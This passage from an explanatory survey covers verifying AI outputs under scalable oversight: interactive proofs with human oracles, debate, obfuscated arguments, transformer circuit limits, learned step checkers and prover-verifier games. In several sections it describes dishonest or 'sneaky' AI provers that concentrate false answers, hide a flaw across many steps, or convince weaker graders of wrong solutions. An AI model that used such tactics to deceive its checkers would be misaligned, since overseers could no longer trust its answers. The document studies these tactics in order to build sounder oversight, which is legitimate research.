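Random oracles are an extreme case. Fortnow warned against inferring anything from them about computation without oracles. A real lawyer's answers are also far from random, since someone who approves a standard clause will probably approve a near copy. The theorems rule out a method that works for every oracle and every computation, but methods that make further assumptions could still exist.

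### Irving's heuristic

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes a rule from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Geoffrey Irving explained why in 2025. Developers can ask people questions, but nobody has a circuit for human judgment, let alone a polynomial that extends it to a finite field.

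Irving offered the rule only as a heuristic. He had no exact definition of a non-relativising result, and he thought an application that broke the rule could be good news, because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule covers settings where something like a human does the verifying. A stronger verifier allows other methods, for example when self-proving models learn to prove their answers to a fixed algorithm, or when a claim has a formal specification.

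He also regarded relativisation as necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that both sides can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not what an AI system may know without being able to explain it to a human.

### Outputs that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover records all the questions and answers. Checking that this record leads to the claimed output doesn't require the oracle, so ordinary interactive proofs can do it. If the claimed output is false, any record that leads to it contains more than a fraction ε of wrong answers, so the verifier can find a wrong answer by sampling.

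With ε = 1%, for example, a random sample of 459 answers includes a wrong one at least 99% of the time, whether the record holds ten thousand answers or ten million.

The verifier must also confirm that the sampled questions are the ones the computation would ask, which is difficult when questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into d levels, so that each depends only on answers from lower levels, and work back through the levels one at a time. The prover sends a checksum of each level at the start, which prevents it from changing the record later. The verifier asks the oracle roughly d/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the chosen security level. If soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power, about 1/ε questions and a constant number of rounds are enough.

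Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

This does not help with the contract. Suppose five lawyers read each clause and the majority decides. A prover can then hide a bad clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. A checker must sample about 1,030 answers at random to have an even chance of catching at least one of the three, about twice the 500 it needed with a single lawyer. Majority voting protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its false answers on one clause.

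### Oracles that supply polynomials or signatures

Another protocol by Chen and colleagues works for computations that are not robust, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. The verifier needs only one oracle query, though soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. One query is enough because, as in a PCP, the verifier can test many recorded answers together by checking a polynomial at one random point.

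Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy must then supply the polynomial's values, and each value can depend on every entry in the database. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but it does not currently apply to a human judge.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) have the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The laboratory signs each test result together with the question, or the physician signs each judgment. Checking a recorded answer is then an ordinary computation, which a PCP can encode. The method works for every computation, however sensitive, if collision-resistant hash functions exist and the signer keeps the key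 secret and signs only genuine answers.

Someone still has to give every answer once. For the contract, a lawyer would have to read and sign all 1,000 clauses before the prover could write its certificate, and an AI system's prediction of the lawyer's answers could not replace them. The certificate saves work for later verifiers, such as a business partner who trusts the lawyer's signature.

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. They prove that some computations cannot be verified without signatures unless the prover reveals its secret, even if the verifier can run for as long as the original computation. For example, a company may want to show that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test, but a partner cannot order the test without learning the molecule's structure. If the test results are signed, the partner can check the claim without learning anything else about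 the molecule.

### Rewinding the prover

A verifier that runs the prover on its own computers can also save a snapshot of the AI system's state just after the system has computed its encoded record. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability. The verifier asks for one symbol, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the other questions, so it cannot fit its answers to them. Kilian's method uses a hash of the whole proof for the same purpose.

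Because rewinding needs no cryptography, the protocol is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is drawing more scrutiny to cryptographic assumptions. The computation must still be robust, and the verifier asks roughly 1/ε questions. Soundness fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on circuits with between 256 and 67 million oracle gates. The oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions when the probability of accepting a false claim was set at 2⁻⁴⁰. It ran faster than direct evaluation only for circuits with more than about seven million oracle gates, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. If the questions are sampled independently, 76 of them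 give an error as low as 2⁻⁴⁰ only when at least about 31% of the recorded answers are wrong. These circuits would therefore have to tolerate far more wrong answers than the contract does.

### Two competing provers

In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They showed that debates can settle every PSPACE problem, and this result relativises.

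Brown-Cohen and colleagues made debate efficient for the provers as well. In their simplest protocol, the first prover writes out the whole computation, including its predictions of the judge's answers. The second prover points to one step it considers wrong. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one question to the judge. In the contract example, the second prover names clause 412 and the lawyer reads only that clause.

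The earlier lower bound does not apply to this protocol because the second prover tells the checker where to look. If the record is false, an honest second prover can find a wrong step by going through it. No step in a correct record will fail, whichever one the second prover names. The record is the same kind as a tableau with recorded answers, but the second prover runs all the checks instead of the checker.

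This version works only if the verifier can question separate copies of each prover. In another version, the first prover states the machine's configuration halfway through the run, the second chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step remains. A run of a million steps takes 20 rounds, but the verifier has to read whole configurations.

Human judges do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow random answers. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the first prover might predict that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If the second prover disputes this, the verifier polls raters and compares the result with the prediction. The number of polls grows with K², where K is a constant such that shifting the probability of each answer by at most δ shifts the probability of the final output by at most Kδ. Debate therefore saves work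 only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The contract is also too sensitive for this version. If the lawyer's chance of approving each clause falls from 100% to 99.99%, the chance of approving all 1,000 falls by nearly ten percentage points, so K is close to 1,000. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million polls. The theorem therefore describes how the number of polls grows, but doesn't give a number that is practical for human raters.

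Chen and colleagues object to debate's assumptions that the two AI systems have equal abilities and an incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them is truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had noted that debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that refuting is easy in their model, but only for arguments written out in steps that people could check.

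### Arguments that hide their flaw

An AI system may reach an answer in a few steps that no human can judge, while an argument made only of steps humans can judge would be too long to write. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving model this with a second oracle that represents the AI systems' own intuition and can answer every question the human oracle can, as well as others.

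A recursive debate avoids writing out a full argument by expanding only the disputed steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each would expand into 1,000 steps that a human can check, so the full version has a million. In the debate, the first prover writes the original 1,000 steps and the second disputes one. The first expands that step into another 1,000, and the second picks one of those for the human to check. The first prover writes only 2,000 steps in all.

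This fails if the second prover knows that the argument is wrong but cannot tell where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described such obfuscated arguments in 2020, with an example from cryptography. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A dishonest prover claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into a million intervals, and asserts that none of the intervals contains a factor. At most two of the million assertions are false. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but finding a factor is much harder, so an opponent who guesses an interval has at most a two-in-a-million chance of being right. In a tableau, the opponent could find a broken window by testing each one, because every window is easy to check on its own.

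Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a reply that uses trapdoors. The second prover multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the first prover which interval contains a factor. If the copy fails, the second prover can reveal the factor to show that the first prover cannot answer such questions. This works only if the second prover can create questions whose answers it knows and the first prover cannot distinguish them from real ones.

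For some problems, such as finding an input with a prescribed hash value, nobody can easily create a solved example. If the hash value may vary, one can choose the input first and then compute its hash. A commenter on the article asked why the first prover could not reply "I don't know". One answer in the discussion was that this reply would count against the prover only if the planted question were provably about as hard as the original, and that no one yet knew how to state such a condition usefully.

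Another commenter suggested that obfuscation may be rare, since the error has to be spread thinly over many steps and most lies would soon lead to a contradiction. The response was that weaker forms are common. For example, a prover asked to find the best of something may offer its best answer so far while knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can often expose this, but in the factoring example a little extra time does not help.

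Chiesa and colleagues cite a later reply from 2025, prover–estimator debate, in which the second AI system estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true instead of having to find the false part. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only under a stability assumption, which is roughly that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion.

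## What one pass of a transformer can check when the steps are written out

A transformer's forward pass lies in TC0, so one pass cannot work through an arbitrarily long chain of steps unaided. With suitable weights, though, one pass can check a certificate in which the steps are written out. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a converse result that it credits to Merrill and Sabharwal: a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any TC0 circuit family whose circuits a simple program can construct, provided that its layers become wider as the input grows. The checkers for running products, tableaux and hinted proofs are all circuits of this kind, so for each of them some transformer can do the same check in one pass. A real model has a fixed width, so it can do this only up to a certain input length.

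### Checking a path and finding one

In April 2026, Feng and colleagues used this converse to explain why models can often recognise a correct argument that they could not have produced. They treat a deduction as a path through a directed graph. Each node is an intermediate conclusion, each edge is a valid inference, and the claim is that node t follows from node s. The certificate is a list of nodes from s to t. The checker confirms that the list starts at s, ends at t, and has an edge from each node to the next. As with the running products, it can test all consecutive pairs at once. The theorem covers graphs given in the prompt and graphs the model memorised during training.

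Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) note in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that a single lookup needs only an AC0 circuit. They write a graph as a table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge leads from i to j. A circuit looks up an entry as it would a cited line of a proof, with one AND gate per entry, so each lookup in a graph of 1,000 nodes takes a million AND gates. A path needs at most 999 edges, so a depth-three circuit with about a billion gates can check it.

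Without the path, the checker has to decide whether any path exists. This problem, called reachability, is complete for NL, the class of problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory if it is allowed to guess. AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in NL into reachability, so a TC0 circuit family for reachability would put all of NL inside TC0. Gai and colleagues assume that no such family exists. Their assumption is safer than the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. The conjecture implies their assumption because NC1 lies inside NL, but reachability could be outside TC0 even if TC0 and NC1 were equal.

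A simple program can solve the problem by calling the model repeatedly. Starting from s, the program queries the model for new nodes reachable from those already found, until there are none left. For N nodes, this takes at most N² lookups and a few bits of memory per node.

Feng and colleagues also argue, mistakenly, that reachability is beyond TC1, the class of problems solved by logarithmic-depth circuits with majority gates, unless TC1 equals NL. Reachability is in NL, and NL lies inside TC1. A circuit can work out which nodes can reach which others within two edges, then four, then eight, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 nodes.

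If no path exists, the certificate can be even shorter. The prover marks every node reachable from s. The checker confirms that s is marked, that t is not, and that no edge leads from a marked node to an unmarked one. For 1,000 nodes, this certificate has 1,000 bits, compared with up to 10,000 for a path, and each of the million edge checks reads three bits.

Many inferences need several premises. Feng and colleagues point out that finding a deduction is then P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as unit propagation. Checking a deduction remains easy if each line cites its premises.

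The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the checker has the graph of valid inferences and can check each step with one lookup. Ordinary prose comes with no such graph, and one of its steps may stand for many edges. This may explain a finding that seems to conflict with the theorem. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that graders judged the steps of difficult mathematics better when they could reason for longer, while sampling many short judgments in parallel hardly helped. It suggests that this is because a grader has to process the steps one after another. The theorem shows that processing them in sequence is unnecessary when every step is small and complete, so much of the sequential work may lie within the steps.

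### A chain of thought is not a tableau

In a tableau, three cells determine the cell below them, but a language model computes each token of its chain of thought from the prompt and all earlier tokens. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026), a model M generates the tokens U₁ to Uₘ on input w if M(wU₁…Uₖ₋₁) = Uₖ for every k. Checking token 5,000 therefore involves the prompt and the 4,999 tokens before it, so the check is not local.

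The check can still be shallow because everything token 5,000 depends on is already written down. The checker can run the model on every prefix in parallel and compare each prediction with the token that follows. Each run is in TC0, and an AND gate combines the results.

In practice, a standard language model can check 5,000 written tokens in one forward pass, although writing them takes 5,000 passes in sequence. The prediction at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position.

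The checker needs the model's weights. If the model samples tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, the prover must also supply the random numbers. Rounding differences between computers can still change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

If every token matches, the text is exactly what this model writes in response to this prompt, but it may still be wrong. If the model loses track of the five cups at instruction 600, recomputing its tokens reproduces the error. The check would let a customer confirm that a company had used the model it charged for, but it makes the answer trustworthy only if the model is reliable. For example, a transformer with specially constructed weights can simulate any Turing machine in its chain of thought, and a transcript from that model would certify the computation just as a tableau does.

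*Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) uses the same parallelism to judge a text's content. A model assesses several prefixes of a draft answer in one forward pass, and the system keeps the longest one the model considers valid. This checks the reasoning itself, but its reliability depends on the model's judgment.

### Certificates that are too short to help

A certificate whose length is logarithmic in the input length gives a constant-depth checker no extra power. If the certificate has at most c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c, there are at most n^c possible certificates. A circuit can include a copy of the checker for each one, with the certificate's bits wired in, and accept if any copy accepts. This circuit still has constant depth and polynomial size, and it doesn't need a prover. For an input of 1,000 bits and a certificate of 20 bits, it contains about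 a million copies of the checker.

Gai and colleagues prove this for chains of thought in which a TC0 circuit checks each token against all the previous ones. One level of AND gates combines the token checks for each possible transcript, and an OR gate over all the transcripts adds a second level. So, under their assumption, a transformer that writes only logarithmically many tokens still cannot decide reachability.

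The argument is about growth rates, and the circuits can be very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token transcripts. A few written steps may therefore help a real model a great deal, even though it remains in TC0.

### How many running parities the prover can leave out

The certificate length that AC0 checkers need to verify parity is known almost exactly. The certificate described earlier gives the running parity after every bit, but the prover can omit most of these values if the checker can compute the parity of the bits in between.

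If the prover gives only every 18th running parity of a million-bit string, the certificate shrinks from a million bits to about 56,000. Each check then involves 18 bits of the string and two running parities. An AND of ORs for the parity of these 20 bits has 2¹⁹ ORs, about half a million. The ANDs of all the checks merge into one, so the whole circuit has depth two and about 29 billion gates.

With depth three, the gaps can be much longer. Each check now covers 400 bits, made up of 398 bits of the string and two running parities. The circuit splits these into 20 groups of 20, computes the parity of each group, and combines the 20 results. Each check takes about 21 million gates, and the certificate needs only about 2,500 bits.

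The matching size bounds for parity imply that a circuit of depth d and size polynomial in n can compute the parity of up to a constant times (log n)^(d−1) bits. The prover can therefore shorten the certificate to about n/(log n)^(d−1) bits. If the gaps between certificate bits grow faster than (log n)^(d−1), no polynomial-size circuit of depth d can compute the parities across them.

No other kind of certificate does much better. If a circuit of depth d can verify that an n-bit string has even parity using an m-bit certificate, then at least one of the 2^m certificates must work for 2^(n−1−m) or more of the 2^(n−1) even strings. Wiring this certificate into the circuit gives a new circuit that reads only the string, accepts at least that many even strings and, because the original circuit is sound, never accepts an odd one.

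This circuit is right about every odd string and about the even strings it accepts, so the fraction of strings it classifies correctly exceeds the fraction it gets wrong by at least 2^(−m). Impagliazzo, Matthews and Paturi (2011), in *A Satisfiability Algorithm for AC^0*, proved that for a circuit of depth d with cn gates, this difference is at most 2^(−n/O(log c + d log d)^(d−1)), where O hides a constant factor. So m is at least n/O(log c + d log d)^(d−1). For polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth, this bound is n divided by a constant times (log n)^(d−1), which matches the length of the shortened list of running parities up to a constant factor. A fixed-depth circuit with only linearly many gates needs a certificate of linear length.

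*Criticality of AC^0 formulae* (2022) states that this bound on the difference is optimal and that Johan Håstad also proved it. For permutations, the prover can also omit a few running products, because the circuit can try every possible value for them. No comparable lower limit is known for TC0 checkers, since nobody has proved that they need a certificate for the permutation product at all.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

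A theorem about what transformers can compute shows only that suitable weights exist. The model must still learn those weights, usually from examples shorter than the cases that matter. Kraus and colleagues study this problem using C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. Under an idealised model of training, a transformer that learns a C-RASP task from short examples also performs it correctly on longer ones.

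A yes-or-no problem is provably in TC0 if a chain of thought for it can be programmed in C-RASP with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings. A transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, but under these assumptions it cannot reliably learn to do so from short examples. For a problem outside TC0, the trained transformer keeps failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training examples become.

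This affects the prover more than the checker. If TC0 differs from NC1, a model that has learned to write running products for short lists of permutations should eventually fail on longer ones. Checking the products is in TC0, so the theorem does not rule out a model learning to check them. But being in TC0 does not guarantee that a model will succeed, because some problems in TC0 may have no C-RASP program.

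Copying long strings and finding the latest value of something are two of the main obstacles. Kraus and colleagues overcome both by changing the format of the record. Each tape cell gets its own token, called a signpost, and the model writes down changes instead of values. If the record for cell 7 contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, the model can count two changes to 1 and one away from it, which means the cell now holds 1. If the supply of signposts grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, with a chain of thought only a constant factor longer than the computation.

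In experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not generalise to longer problems on parity, Boolean formulas or permutations, but signposts and records of changes helped. Signposts should also make checking easier because they show which entries belong together, as pointers do in a step-by-step proof.

A trained model can fail for reasons other than the limits of constant depth. Gai and colleagues combined a small transformer with a search program and trained a second transformer of the same size to imitate the pair. On Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box onto a target, the imitator never matched the pair's accuracy. Larger imitators surpassed one version of the search and narrowed the accuracy gap with another from 65 percentage points to 13. The puzzles all used a five-by-five grid, but the circuit theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit, so it cannot by itself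 explain the gap.

### How many examples a step checker needs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many examples it takes to learn to check the steps of a solution. Their checker reads a problem and the beginning of a solution, and decides whether the last step it has read follows from what comes before. Running it on every prefix locates the first faulty step. The learner chooses from a set H of candidate checkers, and Balcan and colleagues assume that one of them is perfect.

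In the simplest version, the learner sees random solutions labelled with their first faulty step, if they have one. It picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on these examples. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of solutions survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. To eliminate all such candidates with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

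With a million candidates and ε and δ both at 1%, this is about 1,840 solutions. For infinite sets of candidates, Balcan and colleagues replace ln |H| with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the maximum solution length, so longer solutions require only slightly more examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way.

The bound can also be used to estimate how many solutions it takes to memorise a graph of valid inferences. In one of the paper's examples, the valid steps are the edges of an unknown graph. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible edges, and the formula gives about 35 million solutions at the same accuracy. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, it gives about a trillion, so it is of little use for predicting how much data a large grader needs.

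The theory is more informative about choosing between existing graders. With 100 candidates, about 920 labelled solutions are enough if one grader is perfect. If none is, about 200,000 are enough to find a grader whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best.

### Provers that adapt to the checker

These guarantees apply only to solutions drawn from the same source as the examples. A prover who learns that step 7 failed can rewrite it and try again, and the examples include no solutions produced this way. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting a false step accepted, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts would succeed is more than 99%.

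Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, trustable verification. On most problems, the checker must reject every faulty solution. If each problem has only a few accepted solutions and the learner sees them all, it needs the same number of problems as before, about 1,840 in the example. The learner creates its own negative examples by replacing each step of an accepted solution with every other possible step. For a 20-step solution and 1,000 possible steps, this gives about 20,000 examples per problem.

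Such a checker also rejects valid steps that belong to no accepted solution. If each problem has a single accepted solution, a prover can find it by trying each possible step until the checker accepts, which takes at most 20,000 attempts in the example. This makes learning to check as hard as learning to solve. In the graph, this checker must determine which edges lead to t, whereas the checker of Feng and colleagues only has to determine which edges exist.

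If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one, chosen at random, it can avoid ever accepting a faulty solution by accepting only those that every remaining candidate accepts. But it may then need a number of examples proportional to |H| instead of log |H|. With a million candidates, the bound rises to about seven billion examples if the checker is to accept 99% of correct solutions on 99% of problems. In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different small set of solutions, so a correct solution eliminates at most one candidate. The bound is logarithmic again if, for any two candidates, there is a candidate that accepts exactly the solutions both accept. The graph example has this property because the edges that two graphs share also form a graph.

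A later paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), lets the prover adapt while the checker is still learning. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are both tolerable, the checker can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a checker that starts with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes.

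With a million candidates, a checker that must never accept a false step can make up to 999,999 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps. This happens when each candidate objects to a different step, because the checker must reject every step that any remaining candidate objects to, and each mistake eliminates only one candidate. If the checker may accept one false step, it can in this case accept everything until the expert objects, which identifies the right candidate. Across all sets of a million candidates, the maximum number of mistakes falls to 1,413 if one false acceptance is allowed and to 181 if two are allowed.

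A reliable step checker can greatly improve a weak prover. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution correctly about once in a million attempts. If a checker lets it retry each step until that step is right, it finishes after an average of about 40 attempts at single steps.

The checker should learn from its own exchanges with the prover. Balcan and colleagues show that training on recorded exchanges between the prover and an expert can increase the rate of accepted false steps by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. When the trained checker wrongly rejects a step, the prover may give a response that rarely appears in the recordings.

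## Experiments with trained graders that are shown the steps

Several experiments since 2024 directly measure how well existing networks check steps, which can't be inferred from learning theory's bounds on how many examples a step checker may need. The simplest experiment uses an error-free checker and trains only the prover.

### Greatest common divisors with a proof attached

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and to prove its answer. The proof is a pair of integers, one multiplier for each input. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the multipliers 1 and −1 prove it because 212 − 159 = 53.

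The checker is a short hand-written program that tests whether the claimed divisor divides both inputs, and whether multiplying each input by its multiplier and adding the results gives the claimed divisor. Any common divisor of the inputs also divides that sum, so none can be larger than the claimed one. The program therefore rejects every proof of a false claim. TC0 circuits can do all of this arithmetic, whereas Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find the divisor, is a chain of divisions that each depend on the one before.

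Amit and colleagues tested each version of the model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training data | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 99.8% | none required |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Writing the certificate was much harder for the model than finding the answer. After training on answers with proofs, it gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the program accepted, reduced this share but took more than a month on one graphics processor.

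Having the model write out the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the multipliers helped more. The system deleted these steps before the checker read the proof, so they helped only the prover. The models also proved more answers than they could have with only as many steps as their training examples contained.

For each task, this method needs a separate model and a sound checker designed by a person. The checker never makes a mistake, so the experiment also doesn't test how a trained grader would perform.

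### Checkers with too few layers

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trained both the prover and the checker. The first task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten vertices are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the vertices of one can make it identical to the other. The checker was a graph neural network, which labels every vertex and, in each layer, updates each label using the labels of neighbouring vertices. Hammond and Adam-Day controlled how many rounds of updating it takes to tell the graphs apart, which limited how accurate a checker with few layers could be without the prover's help. Of the experiments described here, this one restricts the checker in the way most similar to a limit on circuit depth.

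When the checker exchanged several messages with a prover, it learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. The benefit over a prover that sent random messages was largest for checkers too weak to solve the task alone. A single message from the prover did not help. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference to the task, which has a simple interactive test in which the checker picks a vertex in one graph and the prover must find its counterpart in the other. A full list of matching vertices would be a locally checkable certificate in one message, but the networks had to develop their own messages and nothing led them to send such a list.

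*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) tests language-model agents on the opposite claim, that two graphs are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one graph and renames its vertices, and the prover must identify which graph it picked. If the graphs were isomorphic, the prover could only guess. Some test pairs build on two 16-vertex graphs that remain indistinguishable after any number of label updates.

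Hammond and Adam-Day's second task was to decide whether a Python program does what its description requires. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert subtle bugs into half of a set of human solutions to programming problems. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o-mini was also the checker, and the larger GPT-4o was the prover. After eight rounds of training, a checker that could question one or two provers was around 11% more accurate than one trained alone.

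Part of this gain came from a weak baseline. The training kept only the conversations in which the checker had guessed correctly, which made the lone checker reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true label, the lone checker became much more accurate, while the interactive versions changed little on average.

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, in which small fixed-depth transformers check execution traces (records of a program's steps) of increasing length, some with one forged step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) comes near it, using artificial school mathematics problems whose written steps can be tested automatically, but its checker is a program, not a trained transformer. It found that models can still solve a substantial share of problems after training only on invalid traces. Conversely, the program can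 accept a trace that leads to a wrong answer, because it ignores which operation combines two quantities.

### Training provers to be easy to check

An earlier OpenAI project made checkability a goal of training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 family models of different sizes and school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small grader to predict whether a solution is correct, and then a larger prover that plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the grader. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the grader. The next grader trains on solutions from the earlier rounds, and the cycle repeats.

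For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy was high, but its solutions became so hard to follow that contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions remained as easy to judge. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

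Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw. When GPT-4 scored small portions of these solutions, the average score rose from round to round, but the lowest score stayed very low. The later solutions thus resembled a forged tableau with one broken window, where checking each part can expose the flaw even when most of the solution looks sound. Contractors also found the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

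The method worked when the grader had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable when the grader had only a ten-thousandth. A grader as large as the prover did not become more robust, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a grader similar to itself. The graders withstood longer attacks after more rounds, but each gave one score to a whole solution, so the experiment did not test local checking.

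Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax at about 20 percentage points of accuracy (60% instead of 80%). To avoid it, they left the solver unchanged and trained a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions for a smaller grader without changing the answers. The translator earns reward for convincing the grader of a right answer and loses reward for convincing it of a wrong one.

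Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the grader. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the translated versions 56.9%. A single prover that had to both solve the problems and convince the grader was correct only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee note that its score may also have been low because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

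The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people find them easier to check. About 43% of the translations are still arguments for a wrong answer, so their usefulness depends on how reliably the grader rejects those.

### Steps that name their premises

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders judge a step better when they read only its premises. Their baseline grader read the problem and all the earlier steps before classifying a step as correct or as one of several kinds of error. The alternative checked separately whether the step's calculation was right on its own and whether the step followed from its premises. A program then traced the links between steps to find steps that were valid in themselves but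 depended on an earlier mistake.

Graders identified errors more accurately with premises, by 6 to 16 percentage points. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions to school and competition problems. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of shorter context from that of asking two narrow questions instead of one broad one. Also, no prover tried to deceive the grader.

The solver did not name its premises, so another model had to find them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did best, finding 97.6% of the premises in GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 96.8% in MATH, a set of competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 found only 63.5% and 59.7%. Even a model that finds each premise independently with probability 97% will find all 40 premises of a long solution only 30% of the time. A prover that names its own premises avoids this problem, as long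 as the grader rejects any step whose stated premises are insufficient.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrote whole proofs in a form that is easier to check. A language model divides a proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results it cites are correct. A final call collects the objections, discards trivial ones such as typos, and gives the verdict. If the modules are short, cite few others and are not deeply nested, the amount of text needed for each check does not grow with the length of the proof.

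One competition solution shows why this helps. An early result established that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma cited this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the early result but not the stronger claim. The two statements were far apart in the original solution, but the lemma's module contained both, and the grader found the error.

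Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a grader that reads the original proof, on three sets of proofs:

- **Competition problems:** Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written solutions to 80 problems. After eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per solution.
- **Research papers:** The second set has 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. The modular method found more of them, though both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.
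- **AI proofs of research problems:** The third set has 16 proofs in which expert referees found 24 errors. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and the baseline 54%. About three quarters of the objections were correct in both cases.

The last comparison is the most realistic but also the smallest, since the difference amounts to about three errors.

Barkallah and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Checking each original step without rewriting the proof worked less well than the full method, whether the grader saw the step alone or with the whole solution as context. But when the grader read the entire rewritten proof in one call, it still did better than the baseline. Some of the benefit therefore comes from stating premises and conclusions clearly, and checking the steps separately adds more.

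The model that rewrites the proof may silently repair or distort it. An optional step compares the new version with the original and corrects discrepancies, but it also uses a language model. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training provers to write modules from the start.

### Finding the first wrong step

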